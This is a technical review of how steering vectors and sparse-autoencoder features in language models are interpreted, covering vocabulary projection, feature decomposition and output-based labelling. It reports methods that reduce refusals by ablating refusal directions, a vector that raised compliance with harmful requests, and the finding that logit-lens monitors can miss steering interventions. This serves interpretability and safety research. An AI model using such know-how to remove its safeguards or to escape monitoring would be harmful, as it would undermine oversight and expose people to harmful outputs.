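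Liang and Li also measured how much each token's logit changed when they added the vector. The tokens whose changes differed most between AI-generated and human text included "subsequently", "aforementioned", "plethora" and "rationale", which suggests a link with formal writing. A token's cosine similarity with the vector was a poor predictor of these changes, with a rank correlation of 0.061 with the average logit change and −0.035 with the difference between the two kinds of text. The top 50 tokens by projection and the top 50 by measured change had none in common.

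The effect also depended on the text. The vector moved human texts by −1.671 on average and AI-generated texts by 0.388 along the axis that the detector uses, so a single list of tokens could not have described both effects. This result concerns one vector in one model. The vector is also a hard case for projection because it was trained to separate later activations rather than to promote particular words.

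*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving antonyms, on 12 tasks and six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each vector is the difference between the model's activations on prompts with and without demonstrations of the task. Even vectors that made the model answer correctly more than 90% of the time projected onto incoherent lists of tokens.

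The choice of layer probably explains part of this. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas the logit lens could recover answers from ordinary activations only at layers 28 to 32. The type of task matters too. A vector that makes the model answer with antonyms, such as "cold" for "hot" and "down" for "up", is unlikely to contain every answer, so the later layers have to supply them. Consistent with this, steering worked best on tasks the model could already do fairly well without it.

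Nadaf also looked for the correct answers in the activations of unsteered models. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked more than 10% of the time, but the logit lens put the right answer in its top ten at most 10% of the time, even at its best layer. A tuned lens restricted to rescaling and shifting each coordinate separately failed to close 93% of such gaps, though a full tuned lens might do better. A small nonlinear network recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, which suggests that the activations encoded it in a form that a linear readout misses. No decoder that Nadaf tried could find the answer in the other five.

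Comparing a vector with the model's input tokens can also help. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors for behaviours such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty from small models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. At each layer, they found the highest cosine similarity between a vector and any row of the unembedding matrix, and did the same for the embedding matrix, which holds the starting vectors for input tokens.

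In the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, but not the 14-billion-parameter Qwen version, vectors from the first layers were highly similar to particular input tokens. These early Llama vectors also had large estimated effects on the next token, but Venhoff and colleagues concluded that they captured specific tokens more than behaviour, and steered at layer 12 instead. The early vectors probably captured tokens because sentences in which a model backtracks tend to use the same few words, and an average taken in an early layer mostly reflects those words. Such a vector is easy to describe, but the description applies to the text the researchers extracted it from.

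### Two ways to misread the list

A vector can have content even when its list is unreadable. The vector from Liang and Li and the function vectors both had clear effects, though their lists looked like noise. A list can be unreadable because the vector's layer uses different coordinates, because the vector changes what later layers compute, or because no single token names the concept. A random vector also gives an unreadable list, so an unreadable list alone doesn't show whether a vector is meaningful.

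The same mistake is possible when monitoring a model for tampering. Nadaf applied the logit lens to steered models on tasks where the lens had failed to find the answer without steering. Steering changed the intermediate readouts substantially in Mistral but barely changed them in Llama and Gemma, although it was just as successful at producing the right answers there. A monitor that relied on these readouts could therefore miss the intervention.

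It is also a mistake to treat a readable list as a description of behaviour. A vector that projects onto "sorry", "cannot" and "unable" may make the model refuse requests, or it may only make those words more likely in any text, including a story about someone else's refusal. The list covers only the direct path, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. Todd and colleagues, cited by Nadaf, found that the tokens in a function vector's projection weren't enough to construct a working function vector. Reinforcement learning can also produce late-layer vectors that are more readable than earlier ones but change behaviour less. Zhang and colleagues rate the causal strength of vocabulary projection as only "correlational".

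### When projection is reliable

Projection is most reliable near the end of the model, where few layers remain to transform the vector or respond to it. At the last layer, the logit lens gives exactly the model's output, so *Silent Dissent* leaves that layer out of its analysis. However, steering often works best at earlier layers. Nadaf's vectors were most effective in the first quarter of the model, and Venhoff and colleagues steered their Llama model a little over a third of the way through.

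At earlier layers, projection can still be accurate for directions that act mainly through the direct path, such as the output of a head that directly raises a name's logit. Researchers can't tell from the direction alone whether it acts this way, so they have to test it. They can add the vector to the model's activations on a sample of prompts, measure the logit changes and compare them with the projection, as Liang and Li did. If the token rankings agree, the projected token list is a fair guide to the vector's immediate effect on similar prompts at similar strengths.

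A researcher who has run this test has already measured the changes the vector causes and no longer needs the projection. Projection is more useful for screening large sets, such as the many thousands of features in an SAE, where running the model separately for each one would take too much compute. Some vectors with unreadable lists should still go through the full test, because keeping only vectors with readable lists would have discarded the one from *Steer-to-Detect*.

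## Decomposing a vector into sparse autoencoder features

An SAE's dictionary can have entries for things that no single token describes, such as the end of a harmful request. A steering vector might therefore split into readable features even when its token list is unreadable.

### Encoding and pursuit

The simplest way to split a vector v is to pass it through the SAE as if it were an activation. The encoder computes a coefficient for each feature j:

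aⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ · v + bⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the direction the encoder uses to detect feature j, and bⱼ is a learned constant called the encoder bias. The direction wⱼ can differ from the decoder direction fⱼ. The features with the largest coefficients serve as the interpretation of v. The decoder's output is the reconstruction of v.

Researchers can also discard the encoder and keep only the decoder directions. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls the encoder a "weak" algorithm for finding sparse sums and tries gradient pursuit in its place. For a steering vector, the aim is to find coefficients cⱼ that minimise

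|v − Σ cⱼfⱼ|², with every cⱼ ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

Gradient pursuit starts with no features, so all of v is unexplained. At each step, it adds the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the unexplained remainder. It then adjusts the coefficients of the features chosen so far in the direction that reduces the error fastest, sets any negative ones to zero, and computes the new remainder. This greedy search may miss the best combination, but checking every combination in a dictionary of thousands of features would take far too long.

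*Line of Sight* (2025), which studies a model that handles images and text, fits the coefficients by gradient descent instead. It evaluates the result by its cosine similarity with the original vector and by how few features it uses.

### A difference has negative terms

SAEs describe an activation as a sum of features with non-negative coefficients. But a steering vector is usually a difference between activations, so some of its coefficients should be negative.

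Suppose f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. A prompt that shows some behaviour produces the activation 3f₁ + f₂, and a prompt that doesn't produces f₁ + 4f₂. The steering vector is the difference, v = 2f₁ − 3f₂. The larger term lowers f₂, which a non-negative coefficient can't express. The best non-negative sum of f₁ and f₂ is therefore 2f₁, which leaves out 9/13 of the vector's squared length.

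A larger dictionary can make the interpretation worse. Suppose the dictionary also contains a feature f₃ that is perpendicular to f₁ and has a cosine similarity of −0.8 with f₂. Its dot products with the two activations are −0.8 and −3.2, so an encoder that used f₃ as its detecting direction, with no bias, would give it a coefficient of zero on both prompts. But f₃ has a dot product of 2.4 with v, compared with 2 for f₁, so gradient pursuit picks f₃ first.

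| Allowed features and signs | Best reconstruction | Cosine similarity with v |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂, non-negative | 2f₁ | 0.55 |
| f₁, f₂ and f₃, non-negative | 2f₁ + 2.4f₃ | 0.87 |
| f₁ and f₂, either sign | 2f₁ − 3f₂ | 1.00 |

Adding f₃ brings the reconstruction much closer to v, although f₃ was inactive on both prompts. The behaviour involves less of f₂, but someone reading the feature list would conclude that it involves f₃.

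### Seven steering vectors in Gemma 2

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found this problem in a real model, and a second one caused by the encoder bias. Their main example was a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They made it from 290 pairs of multiple-choice prompts, using the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They chose layer 14 because steering worked best there, and decomposed the vector with a 16,384-feature SAE from the open collection Gemma Scope. They repeated the analysis for sycophancy, survival instinct, coordination with other AIs, hallucination, refusal and a preference for short-term rewards.

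All seven vectors were much shorter than ordinary activations at that layer. For a short vector, wⱼ · v is small, so the bias bⱼ largely determines which features are active. Mayne and colleagues showed this by encoding a vector of zeros. Its most active feature, number 4888, had a coefficient of 89.06, compared with 95.04 for the corrigibility vector. The next feature had a coefficient of 35.94 for the zero vector and 36.34 for the corrigibility vector. The same two features were the most active for all seven behaviours, so a researcher who labelled the vectors by their most active features would have described them all in nearly the same way.

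The bias is large because ordinary activations have components that are present regardless of the text. For example, ordinary activations are strongly negative along feature 4888's detecting direction, and the SAE has learned a bias of 86.20 that offsets this. Subtracting one set of activations from another cancels the shared component but leaves the bias unchanged, with nothing to offset.

Mayne and colleagues looked for negative terms by encoding the original prompts instead of the vector. Of the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts that did not show corrigibility. For each behaviour, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features with the largest differences were negative. This split is roughly what one would expect when comparing two similar sets of prompts, and it means a non-negative decomposition can miss about half of the relevant features.

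They also found a real counterpart to f₃. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the non-corrigible prompts, so the vector should lower it. The encoder gave it a coefficient of zero. Instead, it activated feature 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt but has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with feature 14004.

### Steering with the reconstruction

Mayne and colleagues wanted to explain failures that others had reported when steering with reconstructed vectors. They didn't do this kind of steering themselves. One of those reports, *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, used task vectors (another name for the function vectors described earlier) in Phi-3 Mini. Passing a task vector through the SAE weakened its effect on every task tried, and almost eliminated it for translating English words into Spanish.

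The bias and the missing negative terms clearly make the feature list unreliable. They may also explain the lost steering, but this is less certain, because an SAE reconstructs even ordinary activations imperfectly, and the part it misses may be the part the task depends on.

### Which repairs work?

Rescaling the vector to the length of a normal activation doesn't fix the problem. For feature 4888, the corrigibility vector contributes only about 6 of the 95 units. The other 89 come from the bias and would be present even for a vector of zeros. Making the vector ten times longer would raise its contribution to about 60, but those 89 units would remain. Ordinary activations have a shared negative component that offsets the bias, and rescaling the vector can't restore that component.

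Gradient pursuit avoids the bias problem because it doesn't use the encoder. The form given above still requires non-negative coefficients, so it can select features like f₃. It may also choose unhelpful features for other reasons. In some of the Phi-3 examples, the first 30 or so features it would select are active on a large share of all text. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, tried pursuit with 5 and with 20 features on task vectors in Gemma 1 2B. Neither kept the vectors' full effect.

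Allowing negative coefficients would recover 2f₁ − 3f₂ exactly, and some newer SAEs do allow them. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the coefficients with the largest absolute values, regardless of sign, so that a single feature can represent both ends of a scale such as positive and negative sentiment. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a similar aim. Ordinary SAEs often need two features pointing in opposite directions for such a scale. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives that a quantity needs this opposite pair if it is usually non-zero, but only one feature if it is zero on more than half of inputs.

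Signed coefficients are still ambiguous if the dictionary contains exact opposites, because lowering one feature and raising its opposite are then the same vector. Mayne and colleagues point out that the right description of the vector may then depend on the activation it is added to. Suppose the vector is −3f₂ and the dictionary contains both f₂ and −f₂ as separate features. Adding the vector to an activation of 4f₂ reduces f₂ to 1, while adding it to an activation with no f₂ activates the opposite feature at strength 3. Later layers may respond differently to these changes, and the vector alone doesn't show which will occur.

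Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets of activations separately and then subtracting the coefficients. This solves the bias problem because the SAE receives only ordinary activations, and the sign problem because the subtraction can produce negative terms. In the example, the coefficients (3, 1) and (1, 4) give (2, −3), and f₃ gets zero. But each difference now contains errors from two reconstructions.

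Conmy and colleagues had earlier run a small test of this on a vector that makes GPT-2 XL talk about weddings. The separately encoded version steered noticeably worse at medium strengths and slightly better at high and low ones. Using only features from the wedding prompt worked badly, but adding three to five features from the subtracted prompt greatly improved steering. The negative terms therefore affected behaviour, although Conmy and colleagues couldn't explain why those particular features mattered so much.

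An SAE's training data also affects how well it decomposes a direction. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reconstructed a refusal direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat by encoding harmful and harmless requests separately. It compared two SAEs of the same size, one trained on the Pile, a general text dataset, and the other on chat conversations. On chat data, the general SAE explained 75% of the variance in activations and the chat SAE explained 81%. The gap was much larger for the refusal direction, where the general SAE needed more than 32 features to beat a single feature of the chat SAE.

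The chat SAE's main features were also easier to understand. Two with positive coefficients were active at the end of harmful requests, and one with a negative coefficient was active at the end of harmless ones. In a test with 100 harmful instructions, ablating one chat feature's direction reduced refusals slightly more than ablating the original refusal direction did. These results come from one small model and one SAE per dataset. They suggest that a sound decomposition method may still give a poor decomposition because of the data the SAE was trained on.

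### Refusal and sycophancy in Phi-3

The same work cites an earlier study by neverix and colleagues, which is probably the best-known successful use of gradient pursuit. They decomposed a refusal vector for Phi-3 Mini into two features. One was active on warnings about obscene content and the other mostly on apologies. Subtracting the average SAE coefficients for harmless and harmful prompts gave the same two features, so the result didn't depend on gradient pursuit alone.

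They then ablated the reconstructed direction instead of the original. The model refused fewer harmful requests than when the original was ablated, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not fall. This is good evidence that the features are connected to refusal, but it doesn't prove that they explain the original vector, because ablating an exact reconstruction would have had the same effect as ablating the original. The researchers also warned that using more or fewer features made the results worse, and that they had tested only 100 samples with one safety classifier. They had extracted the original vector from the weights of a modified model, so it may not have been a very good refusal vector.

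The results for the sycophancy vector were weaker. Pursuit found three features. One was active on answers to questions, including some incorrect answers, another may have responded to repeated phrases, and the third was active after the answer to a multiple-choice question. These features are plausible for a vector made from multiple-choice questions, but they relate more to the format than to flattery.

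When a user proposed eating candy for every meal, steering with the original vector made the model endorse the idea. Steering with the reconstruction produced replies that still began by agreeing but went on to say that the idea was bad. In two Gemma models, the researchers could not find any small set of features that reproduced sycophancy steering.

One of the three features carried useful information. Choosing answers to MMLU questions with it gave 56.1% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the model itself. But it did much worse on TruthfulQA questions, so even the label "correct answer" would be too broad.

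### Choosing features by their effect

Kharlapenko and colleagues start from the encoder's coefficients for a task vector and then adjust them to improve the model's performance. If θ is the list of coefficients, their method minimises

(model's error on the task when steered with Σ θⱼfⱼ) + λ Σ|θⱼ|

The second term penalises large coefficients, which pushes unnecessary ones to zero. Across several Gemma models and SAEs, this removed 50–80% of the active features while preserving the task vector's effect. Many of the remaining features were easy to interpret. For example, a feature for antonyms activated in ordinary text on the "and" in "hot and cold", just before the second word of the pair. Steering with one such feature usually improved performance only on its own task or closely related ones.

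The improvement comes from running the later layers during the fit, so the method partly interprets the vector by its downstream effects. The fit no longer optimizes for closeness to the original vector, and the earlier Phi-3 work describes the method's faithfulness to that vector as low. Cleaned vectors sometimes outperformed the originals and worked at layers where the originals failed. The method therefore finds features that can make the model do a task, which may differ from the features that made the original vector work.

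*Disentangling Steering Vectors* trains a new SAE on differences between activations, so that differences are its normal input. The method pairs each activation from one set of texts with a similar activation from a second set, subtracts them, and learns 16 directions from the results. The coefficients are still non-negative, but the SAE can learn a separate direction for a recurring decrease.

The decomposition showed that a vector made by subtracting safe responses from unsafe ones unexpectedly contained some learned directions that made models describe requests as illegal or withhold the details. Responses to dangerous requests probably contain traces of both refusal and danger, and the subtraction keeps both. At layer 13 of Qwen2.5-7B, steering with the full unsafe vector raised a score for complying with harmful requests from 0.018 to only 0.057. Removing a rejection direction from the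 vector raised the score to 0.352.

The gains were much smaller elsewhere. The score reached 0.084 at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.046 at a later Qwen layer, while a later Llama layer showed no improvement over the unsteered model. Even so, the Qwen result shows how researchers can use a decomposition to explain a puzzling effect and make a testable prediction. The researchers note that the decomposition isn't unique and changes with the training sample, the random starting point and the number of directions.

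### Cleaning steering vectors

Other researchers mainly want vectors that steer better. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, encode the activations for both sets of prompts and score each feature by

|difference between its two average coefficients| / (sum of its variances in the two sets)

They multiply the coefficients of the highest-scoring features by 10 to 100, decode the results, and compute the steering vector from these altered activations. They encode the activations before subtracting, so the bias causes no problems and a feature that is stronger in the negative set can contribute a negative term.

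In Llama 3.1 8B, this improved ordinary difference vectors on all six concepts tested. The success rate, measured as a gain over the unsteered model, rose from 20% to 36% for political speech but only from 28% to 30% for corrigibility, a difference of one response out of 50. Amplifying the other features usually made steering worse, which supports the idea that they were mostly noise. In some cases it made little difference, possibly because parts of the concept were spread over features that the score had missed.

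Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, select features by their written labels. They built vectors for five behaviours in Llama 3 8B from only 50 pairs of examples each. A language model then judged whether each feature with a positive contribution was relevant. On average, it rejected 104 features and accepted 7.6.

Subtracting the rejected features raised the average success rate from 45.6% to 49.2%. Adding relevant features that had been missing from the vector raised it to 52.8%, and doing both raised it to 56.4%. Removing the 104 features should have helped more if they had been the main obstacle. The judge chose features by their labels rather than their effects, so some of its choices may also have been wrong. Much of the improvement came from features outside the original vector's decomposition, so it does little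 to explain why the original vector worked.

### What a close reconstruction shows

The decomposition splits the vector v into a reconstruction v̂ and an error e, so that v = v̂ + e. If v̂ is close to v, the chosen features can be combined into nearly the same direction as v. If the features also have reliable labels and were active on the prompts that produced v, the decomposition is a reasonable account of what the vector contains.

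The error can be larger than it sounds. A reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the best possible length still leaves an error about 31% as long as v. For a small push, the vector's effect on the final residual stream splits in the same way:

αJ(h)v = αJ(h)v̂ + αJ(h)e

J(h) is the Jacobian of the later layers at the activation h. If those layers respond strongly to e and weakly to v̂, most of the vector's effect comes from the part the features leave out. Pursuit can't detect this because it measures the error only by its length.

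*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested SAEs in a setting where the true features were known. Some SAE features matched a true feature's direction almost perfectly but had no causal effect when used to represent it. In each case, two true features pointed in opposite directions and the SAE had learned a single feature for both. That SAE feature was active for one of them and never for the other, so intervening on it did nothing when the other was present.

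Geometrically different vectors can still have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that geometrically distinct refusal directions all increased refusal in much the same way, differing mainly in the style of the refusals. The decompositions of these directions could look quite different even though the directions act almost like a single control.

A direct test is to steer with v, v̂ and e separately, on the same prompts and without rescaling v̂ or e. If v̂ reproduces the effect of v and e has almost no effect, the features together account for the behaviour. Removing them one at a time then helps identify which are responsible, though features that interact may need to be removed together.

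## What activates a feature and what the feature changes

A decomposition into SAE features is only as informative as the features' labels. These labels usually come from the texts on which each feature is most active. A researcher who steers with a feature needs to know what adding it will do, and a label that describes the texts correctly can still be wrong about that effect.

### Why the usual label describes a detector

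Labelling a feature from the texts that activate it doesn't use its decoder direction fⱼ or the later layers. Replacing fⱼ with a random vector would therefore leave the label unchanged, but it would change the effect of steering with the feature.

Training connects the decoder direction to the encoder, because fⱼ has to help reconstruct the activations on which the feature is active. But an activation can represent what the model has just read without making the model write about it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly in text about business and finance but promotes the concept of war when amplified. The feature may help produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would explain both observations, but no one would have predicted the effect from the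 activating texts alone.

### Labelling a feature by its output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of describing a feature by its output. One of them, VocabProj, is a direction-based reading. It applies vocabulary projection to fⱼ and gives the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens to a language model, which writes a description.

TokenChange interprets a feature by its effect on the model's output. It first records the model's logits at every position in 32 random passages of 32 tokens each. It then fixes the feature's coefficient at a high value, runs the passages again, and averages each token's logit change over all positions and passages. The language model writes the feature's description from the 20 tokens with the highest average changes and the 20 with the lowest.

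The researchers compared these descriptions with the usual labels in two tests:

- **Input test.** A language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if average activation is higher on the first five.
- **Output test.** The researchers steer the model with the feature and, separately, with two random features. A judge model reads the description and the three sets of texts, and picks the set that matches. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

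A vague description can pass either test, so failures are more informative than passes. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input test first. Two columns cover SAEs trained on the residual stream, one covers SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and the last covers ordinary MLP neurons.

| Source of the description | Gemma 2 2B, residual SAE | Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE | Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAE | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
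|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, from pooled data | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three descriptions, joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

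Activating texts were the best single description of what activates a feature in every column, but they were much less useful for predicting the feature's effects. For the Gemma MLP features, the judge did little better with the usual label than it would have by guessing.

The output-based descriptions did better than the usual activation-based labels on the output test in three of the four columns. The exception is the Llama SAE, where the usual labels matched TokenChange and clearly beat VocabProj, so an activation-based label is sometimes a good guide to a feature's effect. TokenChange, which runs the model, had no consistent advantage over VocabProj, which projects the vector. It was ahead in two columns and slightly behind in the other two. Combining all three sources usually worked best, which suggests that they contain different information.

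Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the usual label with the VocabProj description by hand for 100 Gemma features. The two were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% the VocabProj description gave a more general concept, for another 23% they covered different aspects of the feature, and for 13% they had no clear relation. These figures probably understate the disagreement, because the researchers considered only descriptions that had passed both tests.

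Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Some SAE features appear "dead", meaning no text in the reference dataset activates them. The researchers built prompts from the tokens that such features promote or suppress, and activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features they sampled but only 9% of the dead MLP features. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the start-of-text marker, so these features may still play little part in ordinary text.

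### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature an input score for what activates it and a separate score for what it changes. Both scores use the top 20 tokens in the feature's vocabulary projection. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20.

For the output score, the researchers run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They take the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

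(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is the increase in this quantity over the unsteered model. It is high if amplifying the feature makes the model likely to write a token that the projection predicted.

In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both. Features in the layers between often scored low on both, but they may still affect the output. A feature that acts mainly through later layers can have a large effect on tokens outside its projected list, and the output score doesn't measure that effect.

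A feature can have a high input score and a low output score, or the reverse. A layer 8 feature whose projection lists forms of "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, but strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". The feature seems to signal to later layers that "primary" has just appeared. A layer 22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

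The few features with high scores for both roles often behaved partly like the "primary" feature. The top token in one feature's list was "contact", but steering with that feature produced "lenses", which was further down. This effect makes sense if the feature represents the previous word.

Arad and colleagues then dropped features with low output scores and steered with the rest. The average number of listed tokens per generated text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Part of this gain came from the filter favouring later layers, but filtering also helped among later layers alone, where the average before filtering was about 0.8. The test is somewhat circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same token list.

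AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, provides a more independent test. Its score combines how well the text expresses the concept, how fluent it is, and how well it follows the instruction. In Gemma 2 9B, filtering raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, gains of 86% and 21%. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered results with AxBench's published SAE scores, which were lower than their own unfiltered results. The filtered averages exclude concepts whose features failed the filter, while the published scores for competing methods cover the full set. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07 at both layers.

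### Choosing features without seeing their effects

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI agents to choose features from activation evidence alone. For each of 20 concepts, an agent wrote its own test texts, saw which of 131,072 features in Gemma 2 9B activated, and submitted one. The researchers steered the model with that feature only after the agent had submitted it.

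Each feature's detection score measured how well its activations separated texts with the concept from other texts, from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect separation. For the steering score, a judge model rated how strongly steered responses expressed the concept. The score was the gain, out of 100, over either the unsteered model or steering with a random direction of the same norm, whichever expressed the concept more.

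The best agent averages were 92.91 for separation and 31.47 for steering. Reference features chosen by experts scored 98.92 for separation and 57.75 for steering. So even nearly perfect detectors produced, on average, little more than half the maximum steering effect.

The benchmark's Portuguese task provides only weak evidence of the same gap. Features from four agents produced no Portuguese on any of six instructions. The activation data suggest that these features were also poor detectors of Portuguese, which is a simpler explanation than Tan and colleagues' conclusion that they were correlated with Portuguese but didn't cause the model to write it. One was more active on an English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese version (3.81). The other three were inactive on some ordinary Portuguese sentences and active on unrelated English ones. Three other agents submitted features with separation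 scores between 92 and 100, and all three features made the model write Portuguese.

A feature's activation strength was also a poor predictor of how well it steered. GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature activated much more weakly than the expert feature but steered slightly better, scoring 88.8 against 85.0.

Steering can also show that a feature's label is wrong. The agent GLM-5.2 chose a feature to represent clinical symptoms, but the feature was also strongly active on a patient history containing no symptoms. The agent dismissed this result as negligible. When the researchers steered the model with the feature and asked it to introduce itself, it wrote a rambling medical history. The feature apparently had more to do with the format of clinical documents than with symptoms.

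### Does a feature have one effect?

An output-based label assumes that a feature does roughly the same thing wherever it is active. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this assumption by removing features in many contexts. For a feature j that is active in context c, they compute

Δ(c) = logits(SAE reconstruction without feature j) − logits(full SAE reconstruction)

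Both runs replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so the difference between them isn't due to reconstruction error. At the edited layer, removing the feature changes the residual stream by −aⱼfⱼ, which has the same direction in every context. If the logit changes differ in direction between contexts, the later layers must have responded differently.

The researchers then separate the size of each effect from its direction:

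m(c) = |Δ(c)| and u(c) = Δ(c) / m(c)

The feature's consistency is the average cosine similarity between u(c) and u(c′) over all pairs of contexts. Suppose that removing a feature in three contexts changes two logits by (2, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 3). The first two effects differ in size but have the same direction, and the third changes a different token's logit. The three pairwise similarities are 1, 0 and 0, so the consistency is 1/3. Hoang and colleagues require a consistency of at least 0.80 to say that a feature has one direction of effect.

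If a feature falls short, the researchers check whether its effects lie on one line but with opposite signs, form a few clusters, or stay within a small number of dimensions. They call effects that spread over many dimensions diffuse. If no description meets its threshold, they call the pattern undefined. They report variation in size separately, since a feature can push in the same direction in every context but a thousand times harder in one than in another.

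#### Values and pointers

Hoang and colleagues expected the result to depend on whether the feature acts like a value or a pointer, a distinction they borrow from programming. A value is a piece of data, while a pointer gives the location of data. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying whatever word followed an earlier phrase.

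The researchers looked for value-like and pointer-like features in Gemma 2 2B, using three types of SAE at layer 12. They used an optimisation method to find value-like features that control which country the model gives for a city. To find pointer-like features, they used tasks such as copying random words, applying made-up labels and rules, and translating words, although translation also needs stored knowledge. They kept features active on at least 90% of the examples in a task.

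In one SAE, removing nine of these pointer-like features together reduced accuracy on the made-up labels from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing nine other features with similar activation patterns left it at 93.6% on average.

The table shows the patterns for all features with enough usable contexts. "Other structure" includes features that only partly met the criteria for a low-dimensional pattern.

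| Features | Number | One direction | Other structure | Diffuse | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 0.1% | 14.1% | 24.1% | 61.7% |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 1.2% | 37.3% | 23.7% | 37.8% |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 0.3% | 30.5% | 25.8% | 43.4% |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 31.0% | 66.5% |

Only 28 of the 10,871 cases had one consistent direction. Value-like features had structured effects far more often than pointer-like ones, but the structure usually covered several dimensions. For example, removing a feature for France might raise the logits of other countries in one sentence and of other languages in another.

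Inconsistent logit effects are expected for pointer-like features. A feature that helps with copying should raise "apple" when the word to copy is "apple" and "car" when it is "car", so no single list of tokens describes its function, even though that function stays the same. TokenChange would be particularly unhelpful because averaging over random passages would mostly cancel the effects. A judge who could see the prompts and compare whole responses would be more likely to notice the copying.

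The results don't show that 99% of features are useless for steering. A feature with a consistency of 0.7 would fail the test but could still have a fairly predictable effect, and some features with "other structure" have a clear average direction with variation around it. Hoang and colleagues removed features at their natural strength, whereas steering usually adds them, often in contexts where they would be inactive. Nearly half of the value-like features they selected had too few usable contexts to be classified. The study does show that one measurement in one context, even an accurate one, is a poor basis for labeling a feature.

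### What the vector can predict

The evidence so far favours measuring a feature's effects, but doing this for every feature takes a lot of compute. Some properties of an SAE's vectors can help narrow down which features to test. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour aren't the best set for steering it. Features that resemble the direction of a trained detector tended to steer about equally well, including some that a ranking by correlation would miss.

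Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict how hard a feature is to steer. They defined difficulty as the smallest strength α at which adding αfⱼ raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Their main predictor was neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between fⱼ and the 50 nearest decoder directions in the same SAE.

Features with more close neighbours needed less steering. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between neighbour density and the required strength was −0.546 across 73 features. This is probably because adding fⱼ also moves the activation along every direction similar to fⱼ, which adds to the effect if those neighbours also promote refusal. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times more aligned with an average refusal direction than the neighbours of those that were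 hard to steer.

In one Gemma 2 2B SAE, neighbour density, a geometric measure, predicted the required strength better than a small behavioural test did. Its correlation with the required strength was −0.435, compared with −0.339 for the change in refusals after a single weak push. A weak push may change too few responses to distinguish one feature from another.

The correlation of −0.546 was the strongest of any condition tested. It was only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, and near the end of Gemma 2 2B neighbour density had no clear relationship with difficulty. In Qwen3 8B the sign reversed. Crowded features were more likely never to reach the threshold, and among the features that did, density didn't predict the required strength. Where the method worked, it ranked features by difficulty but couldn't predict the strength each one required. Khan and colleagues had already discarded features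 with little effect on the output, so they were ranking candidates that had passed an intervention test.

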